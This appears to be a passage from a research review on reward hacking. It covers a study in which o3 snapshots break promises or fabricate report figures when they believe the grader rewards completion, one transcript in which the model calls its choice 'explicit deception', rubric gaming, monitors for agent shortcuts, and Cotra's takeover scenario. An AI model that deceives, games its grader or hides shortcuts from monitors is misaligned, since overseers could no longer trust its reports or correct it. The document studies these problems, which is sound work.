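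The researchers created that belief by training the model further on fictional documents. They used a language model to write thousands of these in the style of news articles, memos and textbooks. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared their behaviour. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and try to please the evaluator.

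Using both sets matters because a model that adopts a style of code after reading that the grader likes it may only have inferred that users like it too. That explanation fails when the documents say that users want the opposite.

The main test used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during the reinforcement learning that gave it its capabilities, before any safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and it could complete the coding task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

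| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it saw any documents, so it broke its promise by default. The documents had their large effect when they said that the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could fabricate figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

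In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, worked out that the unit tests would then fail, and decided to make the promise and use the tool anyway. It described this as "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking. In another, the model recalled only the grader's preference, so not every case involves a knowing choice. But this one is a very clear example of a model that understood what people wanted and instead did what it expected would be rewarded.

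A broader test used choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Its documents set the grader's preference against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, late snapshots followed the grader's preference more than early ones did, though the increase was clear in only two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the others. Little changed between snapshots when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. Better absorption of documents should have strengthened the influence of every authority, so it is less likely to explain the increase on its own.

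Training a model to hack had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS 120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about the hacks these models had learned. Models that showed almost no change on tests of broad misalignment still seem to have become more attentive to what a grader might want. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, which behaved well when no grader was visible, fits this pattern.

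The study is limited to one training run of one model family, on mostly short tasks, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The further training may have changed more than the beliefs it targeted. A more capable model might notice that somebody had planted the beliefs. The results can't show how much of the tendency would survive good safety training, though the researchers worry that such training could teach a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing its underlying preferences.

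If that worry is right, a model that understands people better can make more sense of a constitution, but it can also infer more accurately who is grading it and what they will accept. Tests in which a model answers questions about values reward both skills equally. Barnett's argument depends on models showing people their actual judgement of an outcome, and a model that has learned to track its grader may give a different judgement when it believes the grader wants one.

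## Attempts to train on richer objectives, and the case for simple ones

If a model learns to seek its grader's approval, a richer objective helps only where that approval is hard to win without doing the work. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on written criteria in medicine, science and programming, and some have checked the results with judges they didn't use in training. Training on detailed criteria usually works better than using a single overall score, but models also learn to game the criteria.

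### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward in six steps.

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question alone.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
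4. A judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. Each answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
6. Training makes the answers that beat the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely.

In symbols, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as passing the tests.

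The coding agent with the table of memorised answers shows what this can and can't fix. Suppose the genuine routine fails three of the 20 tests and the table fails on empty input.

| Criterion | Weight | Honest routine | Table of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the test file alone | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Handles empty input | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses sensible names | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
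| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The table of answers still scores higher than the honest routine, because the rubric has no criterion against it. If the developers add one, "works out the answer instead of looking it up", with a weight of 1.0, the honest routine scores 0.74 and the table 0.56, so training favours the honest routine. But if the table's code is disguised well enough that the judge marks the new criterion as met, the table scores 0.82 and training favours it again. A rubric can therefore fail because it leaves something out or because the judge misapplies it.

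### Gains over a single mark

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. In the rubric versions below, the judge read all the criteria and then gave one mark from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted sum.

| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score (%) |
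|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and a rubric drawn from a reference answer worked best. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than writing criteria for each question.

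In the main comparison, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, relative to training with the bare mark. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing, so an answer that exploits its weaknesses would score well in both. The GPQA-Diamond questions have known answers, so the smaller gain is better evidence of real improvement.

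Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared a similar method with training on two leading reward models. They had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. A judge model scored responses on each item, and where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged in the program's result. Checklists were the only method that improved the trained model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests whether answers meet detailed instructions, checklists raised the score from 78.1% to 84.1%, while the two reward models raised it to 82.0% and 83.5%. One of the reward models did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

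Even in these experiments, the model sometimes gamed the checklists early on by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly, and gave this requirement the highest possible weight.

Rubrics can also supplement a simple reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either alone.

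### How models game a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a much stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many all three frontier models rejected.

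With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced almost the same rise under the weak judge in medicine. Using a larger model made a fixed grader neither safer nor much easier to exploit, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment with two sizes of language model.

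The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, treated something as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted a claim that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

A better judge can't make up for what the rubric omits. When the three frontier models used the rubric to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than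 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong, so the model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is correlational and comes from only one training run per setting. The answers were also judged by models without the rubric. Judge models usually favour long answers, though, so their preference for the shorter originals is hard to dismiss as a bias.

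*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on science rubrics reached 67.5% on new questions around step 200, as scored by a strong judge not used in training. By step 600 its score had fallen to about 46%, while the training judge's score kept rising. The average score over the last 200 steps was 16 points below the peak for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 22 for a 4-billion one and 17 for the 8-billion one, so the decline didn't grow or shrink steadily with model size.

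A model's abilities may still affect how fast it exploits a grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to an ordinary grader. In one version, an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 for praising itself. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It started between steps 68 and 478, and tended to start sooner when the rewarded quirk was already more common in good answers.

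Once the model discovered a trick that earned a bonus, its use of the trick usually increased quickly. The exception was a rigid format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other tricks. A more capable model could presumably produce the format reliably. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 36.1%, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4%.

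### How robust reward models are

Reward models have weaknesses before any optimisation begins. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one with a deliberate fault, so guessing would pick the better answer half the time. The faults included citing invented authorities, dropping necessary caveats and answering a slightly different question. In the legal and policy pairs, the two answers were almost equal in length, so a preference for long answers couldn't explain the errors.

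| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Better answer scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 | 67.5 |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 | 70.0 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 74.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 82.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 | 79.9 |

In the one family that appears at two sizes, the model that is eleven times as large scores about 10 points higher. But the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 12 points, and the largest model does worse than one with 3 billion parameters. How developers trained a reward model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

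The averages also hide severe weaknesses. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the better answer higher only 21% of the time when the worse answer's fault was a missing caveat. Training a language model on these scores would strongly reward it for sounding certain.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to repair reward models without retraining them. The models compute a score as $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is a list of internal features of the answer and $w$ gives each feature a weight. The researchers take pairs of answers that the model ranks wrongly, find the direction in which the faulty answers' features differ from the good ones', and remove the part of $w$ that points in that direction. If $w$ were (3, 4) and the faulty answers differed only in the first feature, the new weights would be (0, 4). In practice they remove several directions at once, and they often subtract slightly more than the full amount,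 which leaves a small weight of the opposite sign.

The repair raised accuracy on the targeted faults by 21.1 percentage points on average, 13.7 points more than the better of two retraining methods. Accuracy elsewhere sometimes fell slightly. For the best model, accuracy on faults the repair didn't target went from 91.2% to 89.6%. The tests used fixed pairs of answers, though, and training would push a language model toward faults that nobody had put in the test.

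### When checking falls behind

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) argues that for coding agents, checking a plausible solution has become harder than producing one. A good check has to be practical to run throughout training, cover what the user wanted and resist gaming, and the paper argues that most existing checks meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are practical to run and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what the user wanted. Judge models are also practical to run and cover more, but they are easy to exploit. Expert review is too slow and expensive to use throughout training.

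The team's largest measured effect came from adding a monitor to ordinary tests. The monitor reads the record of the agent's actions, and training penalises shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table shows averages across three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
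|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points while the rate of apparently legitimate solutions rose by 20 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the worse agent. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the shortcuts, so the 0.6% doesn't include any that the agent learned to hide from it.

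For web pages, the team tried judges that read the code and looked at screenshots, using a checklist of about 26 items per task. Agents trained with these judges wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. Agents trained with a judge that clicked through the page in a browser made better pages, without the growth in code length. Checking more of what a user would experience seems to have helped more than a longer checklist would have.

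A longer list of instructions can make a judge worse. The team tested successive sets of instructions for an agent that grades entire programs. With the first set in the comparison, the agent picked the best of up to four programs 57.9% of the time. The fourth set raised this to 67.4%, but a fifth, with more prohibitions and procedures, lowered it to 59.6%. More capable models do help with checking. With the fourth set, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4%, the best result of any judge model tested.

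A model trained only on programs this kind of grader had approved scored 23.5%, modestly above the 21.6% scored by one trained on a random selection of the same size. A model trained on all the programs, about twice as many, scored 24.8%.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the model being trained becomes more capable, and that developers have to keep improving the checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that checking what agents did is often a bigger obstacle than the agents' ability. The Qwen experiments support the advice to keep improving checks better than the claim that every fixed reward eventually fails. They show checks failing as training continues, but they don't compare agents of steadily increasing capability under one fixed reward.

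### Whether one number is enough

One argument for simple objectives is that they can produce a wide range of abilities. *Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. Its example is an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help, because the world it acts in is complex even though its reward is simple.

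The hypothesis has since become more plausible, because training on verifiable rewards, such as checks on final answers, has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. But the hypothesis is about how an agent becomes capable, so someone can accept that one simple reward is enough for intelligence and also accept the decay claim. The pebble collector could acquire all those skills and still treat beaches and people only as means of getting pebbles.

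Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), which extends their earlier case for keeping objectives separate. They argue that a single reward number doesn't account for some features of biological and artificial intelligence. Even if it could produce general intelligence, they argue, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable.

Separate scores let an agent adapt more easily when priorities change. Suppose plan A scores 9 for speed and 1 for safety, and plan B scores 5 for each. An agent that has learned only the totals rates both plans 10. If safety is then made to count double, that agent has to learn again, whereas an agent that kept the scores apart can immediately work out that A is worth 11 and B is worth 15.

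Rubric training takes a middle course, in which the judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula then adds the results into one number. Mahmoud and colleagues could see from the separate assessments that their model was improving on completeness but not on correctness, though the training used only the total.

### Rewards from measurements

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that agents trained only on human judgements of their plans can't learn strategies that the judges don't appreciate. They propose that agents learn instead from the measured consequences of their actions, such as exam results, energy use or a patient's heart rate.

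The user would still guide the process. Someone might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. This reward would change over time according to how satisfied the user was. If an agent began to pursue some measure to excess, people would notice and the reward would change before the agent did much harm. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on revising a proxy supports the basic idea, but only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

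The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the plan leaves the central problem unsolved. If the agent's reward ultimately depends on the user's satisfaction, a sufficiently capable agent can get that reward by deceiving or pressuring the user, or by taking control of the signal. People can also correct the agent only if it lets them see what is wrong and change its reward, and an agent that wants its current reward has reason to stop them. Byrnes thinks finding a reward that would make an agent care about people is an open technical problem.

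Byrnes's objection is most serious for agents well beyond today's. With current models, learning from users has measurable benefits. The Qwen team took conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model classify the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Rejection made up 20.0% of the replies and approval only 3.5%, because satisfied users usually just move on to their next request. Training that imitated all the conversations equally gave a score of 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while training that favoured approved responses and discouraged rejected ones gave 59.8%. The team decided against building a reward model from this feedback because it expected a stronger agent to exploit the difference between that model and what users wanted, which is a mild version of Byrnes's worry.

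### Simpler measures in narrower domains

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, makes a different case for simplicity in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026). He blames the year's security breaches on how companies train general models. They optimise one model for coding, then for legal work, then for advanced mathematics, each time training on an imperfect metric and changing the weights of the whole model. He suspects that every round distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes.

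Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that each work in one narrow domain. If a model does only legal work, it doesn't matter how its training would affect its behavior in other kinds of work.

Experiments that trained models to hack give Acemoglu's diagnosis mixed support, since only some of those models went on to misbehave more broadly. He says it is impossible to know for sure.

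Narrowing an agent's domain, one of Acemoglu's two proposals, reduces what the agent can do, so it can't make the reward any more hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But coding is already fairly narrow, and most documented reward hacking happens there. He also expects that most narrow applications would use part of a general model. That model might still have all its other abilities, so the restrictions around it would have to work.

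The argument for simpler metrics holds against some richer rewards, such as Yao and colleagues' credit for naming objects in an image. A criterion that is easy to fake can do more harm than good, so a short list of demanding criteria may work better than a long list of easy ones. The argument is weaker as a general rule, because an optimiser can sacrifice whatever a metric leaves out, and a simpler metric leaves out more.

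### What each response costs

Enriching the objective has the best evidence of benefits, but good judges are expensive. The strong judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only every 20 steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training begins, but a person or model must first find the defects, including what each rubric omits.

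Narrowing the task gives up some of the usefulness of a general model. A company would need several systems instead of one, and people or a coordinating system would have to handle work that spans them. The benefits are also the least certain of the three, since Acemoglu offers no measurements.

Limiting optimisation can take very little effort. Yang and colleagues' method leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion provides a constant target. Leaving out about half the criteria kept the science score near 53% at step 600, compared with 46% without the method. But every version had peaked between 67% and 70% around step 200, so stopping there would have given a much higher score. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need an outside judge. They compared the probability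 the model assigned to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its context. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the reference judges' score.

Stopping early also gives up any gains a better objective could have produced with more training. On HealthBench, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model peaked at 29.3% under the weak judge but was still improving under the strong one when training ended, at 31.6%. Without a rubric, however, the frontier models preferred the answers from before that training, so a developer who waited for the strong judge's score to level off would have stopped too late.

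## Expert surveys and dated forecasts

Both forecasts and experiments can help estimate how soon simple objectives will become inadequate. AI researchers have answered survey questions about the underlying problem since 2016, and a few people made predictions early enough that we can now check them, though very few of them gave a date.

### What researchers think of Russell's argument

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading machine learning venues. In the first three, it showed some respondents Russell's passage about the variables that an objective leaves out. Russell also claims in it that human values are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep running and to acquire resources so it can finish its task.

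Respondents then answered three questions. One was "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The other two were how valuable it is to work on the problem today and how hard it is, both compared with other problems in AI.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which received 352 responses from 1,634 researchers contacted, a rate of 21%. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), about two thirds of those asked considered the problem at least moderately important, and a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in the field. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 responses, a rate of 17%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew on six publication venues instead of two and had 2,778 responses,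 a rate of 15%. Each person saw only some of the questions, and in 2023 about 1,300 people answered each of these three questions.

| Question | Answer | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important? | Not a real problem | 4 | 5 |
| | Not an important problem | 14 | 9 |
| | Moderately important | 24 | 32 |
| | Very important | 37 | 41 |
| | Among the most important in the field | 21 | 13 |
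| Valuable to work on today? | Much less than other problems | 10 | 8 |
| | Less | 30 | 22 |
| | As valuable | 33 | 39 |
| | More | 19 | 22 |
| | Much more | 8 | 9 |
| Hard? | Much easier than other problems | 5 | 3 |
| | Easier | 9 | 10 |
| | As hard | 29 | 30 |
| | Harder | 31 | 36 |
| | Much harder | 26 | 21 |

The share who considered the problem at least moderately important rose from about two thirds in 2016 to 82% in 2022 and 86% in 2023. The share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems rose more, from a third to 60% and then 70%. But the share who put it among the most important problems fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023. That fall is probably not due to chance. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 263 people answered a related question about safety research in 2022, and if about as many answered this one, the fall is about three standard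 errors.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports their views on when AI will outperform people and on the risk of human extinction, but leaves unclear whether the survey repeated the Russell question, so the trend on that question can be followed only to 2023. Any answers from the 2024 survey would predate the incidents of 2026. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Those researchers are the most likely to have watched a frontier model game its training.

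### What such answers can show

The answers show that most researchers who publish in the field don't regard the problem as a confusion, and over half expect it to be harder than other problems in AI. They don't show when anyone expects simple objectives to fail, since a respondent could call the problem very important while thinking of systems 50 years away. The passage also makes several claims, so a respondent may have accepted the one about self-preservation but not the one about missing variables.

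Slate Star Codex, discussing the 2016 survey, pointed out that a person can expect AI very soon and think it safe, or expect it much later and think preparation urgent. The later surveys fit this. In 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In 2022 that date was 2060, almost unchanged, but their ratings of Russell's problem had risen. In 2023 the date was much earlier, 2047, yet the share who thought the problem more valuable to work on than other problems had risen only from 27% to 31%. That share should have risen more if researchers believed that the problem becomes urgent as capability arrives.

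The dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers asked when AI could do every *task* gave 2047, and those asked about every *occupation* gave 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. A blog post, *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, questions whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then leave it unused for generations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says that its respondents are experts in AI but are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting.

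*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics in general that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the method. This has some support, since in 2016 the researchers compared respondents with 399 nonrespondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. But they couldn't compare opinions, where bias would matter most.

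### Earlier predictions and what followed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described reward hacking as manageable in the simple systems of the time, since developers could notice a broken reward and replace it without much harm. The paper warned that the problem may become more severe with more complicated reward functions and agents that act over longer timescales. Co-authors Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman later worked on experiments that tested parts of this warning.

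The paper's prediction that harm would grow as agents ran for longer has held up well. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 worked for many hours and did far more harm than the boat-racing agent of 2016. All 13 models in Thaman's benchmark used shortcuts more often on tasks that took more steps. Agents that run for longer are also more capable and have access to more systems, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of time.

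Amodei and colleagues predicted that complicated rewards "may" be a source of reward hacking, a claim worded so cautiously that hardly any result could disprove it. The prediction matters for the hope that richer objectives will replace simple ones as AI improves, and its record is mixed. Rubrics generally improved on a single overall mark, but criteria that were easy to fake, such as Yao and colleagues' image keywords, made models worse.

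Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt predicted more firmly in 2022 that reward hacking would become more pronounced unless developers took countermeasures. Developers have taken them, which makes the prediction hard to score. For example, if hacking rates without countermeasures would have been 10%, 20% and 40% over three generations of models, and countermeasures prevented 50%, 80% and 95% of the hacking, outsiders would see rates of 5%, 4% and 2%. Hacking would appear to be declining even though the underlying tendency doubled with each generation. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't refute the prediction. High rates in other companies' models don't confirm it either, since those companies may have trained on worse tasks.

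The fairest test is to train models of different sizes on the same flawed reward without trying to prevent hacking. In such tests, hacking rose steeply with size in Beigi and colleagues' coding models, fell in Yao and colleagues' image models and hardly changed between Gao and colleagues' two language models. So the prediction holds for some objectives but not in general. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus shows what a strong model learns from 80 hackable environments, but establishing a trend for frontier models would also require results from weaker models trained on the same environments.

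Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the most ambitious of these arguments in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a company that trains one very capable model on many kinds of computer work, using human feedback and only the basic safety measures that commercial pressure would produce anyway.

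1. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so the answer that earns the most reward is sometimes not the honest or helpful one.
2. A model that understands its situation does better by working out what the raters will reward than by being honest throughout. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
3. When raters catch and penalise a deception, the model may learn to be honest, but it may equally learn to avoid getting caught.
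4. Once many copies of such a model are at work in the world, they could secure more reward by taking control than by continuing to please people.

The evidence for the second step is now fairly strong, at least in one training run. In Højmark and colleagues' study, whether a late snapshot of o3 kept its promise depended largely on what it believed its grader rewarded. There is less evidence on the third step. When Beigi and colleagues closed two loopholes, their model moved to the remaining one, which resembles the third step, but the model was not hiding from anyone.

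The fourth step remains untested, and the limited evidence so far doesn't favour it. Hacker-Opus showed no sign of seeking reward beyond its current task. But Cotra was writing about far more capable systems, so she could reasonably reply that it is too early to tell.

The conditions she assumed have also changed. Automatic tests now supply much of the reward for coding agents, so models often learn to exploit mistakes in the tests rather than in people's judgement. Developers use specific countermeasures, such as monitors and inoculation prompts, so the condition in her title no longer exactly describes the leading companies. If no takeover occurs, we won't be able to tell from that alone whether her argument was wrong or the countermeasures worked.

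### A worked extrapolation

Since few people have published a dated forecast of the specification gap, it is tempting to build one from two published trends. METR's earlier plot showed the length of task that models can complete doubling every four months. At that rate it grows tenfold in

$$4 \times \log_2 10 \approx 13.3 \text{ months}.$$

In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores was about 27 percentage points larger for each tenfold increase in lines of code. If the programs that people request from agents grow in proportion to task length, and nothing else changes, that gap will widen by about 27 points in 13 months.

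The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast is poor. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. The 27 points arrive in under 10 months with METR's estimate of 89 days, but take nearly two years with the older estimate of seven months. The line also can't continue for long, because a gap between two pass rates can't exceed 100 points, and even starting from zero it would reach that limit in about four years.

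The assumption about code size is doubtful because METR measures how long a task takes a person, and hours don't convert into lines of code at a fixed rate. Someone may spend a week finding a bug and then fix it by changing one line. Companies also don't have to give a model the longest job it can manage.

The assumption that nothing else changes is worse, since it contradicts the trend the forecast relies on. Task length grows because models improve, and SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models. If next year's model handles a program of 100,000 lines as well as this year's handles one of 10,000, the gap on the larger program next year will equal the gap on the smaller one this year, and the predicted increase will be zero instead of 27 points. If the length of the programs companies request grows more slowly than the models' ability, the gap will shrink.

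SpecBench's slope also comes from comparing jobs of different sizes at one time, so it can't determine which of these cases will occur.

Forecasters of AI capability face a similar difficulty in setting thresholds. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They previously based this forecast on METR's time horizons, but now say the method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to that level of ability. They have added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. Forecasting when a pass rate will become inadequate requires a similar capability threshold, which would differ from one objective to another.

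### Forecasts that give a date or a probability

Few people have made dated forecasts of whether reward hacking will be solved or get worse. Russell predicts that building machines to optimise objectives fixed by people "will become progressively untenable in real-world applications", because people can't specify those objectives completely and correctly, but he gives no year. Cotra gave no date for her scenario either. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list 2040 as Cotra's median year for the arrival of very advanced AI, which is a different question.

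The closest thing to a dated forecast comes from the 2023 survey, in which 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The boat agent had already done that in 2016. An unexpected method may also be what the user wants, such as a shorter proof, so this result is weak evidence about the specification gap.

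In the same survey, only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice. This result bears on whether people could detect gaming. The failure of Anthropic's monitors in the Mythos 5 case is consistent with the respondents' pessimism.

Forecasts are scarce partly because there is no agreed quantity to predict. Rates of reward hacking depend on the tasks, the prompt and the method of detection, and benchmarks change before anyone can check a prediction about them. A usable question would fix all of these in advance. For example, METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks in early 2026. Forecasters could estimate that share for the best models available at the end of 2028, on new tasks of the same relative difficulty and with the same rules for what counts as cheating. They could also give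 a separate estimate for models trained without countermeasures. Only this second kind of forecast would properly test Pan and colleagues' prediction.
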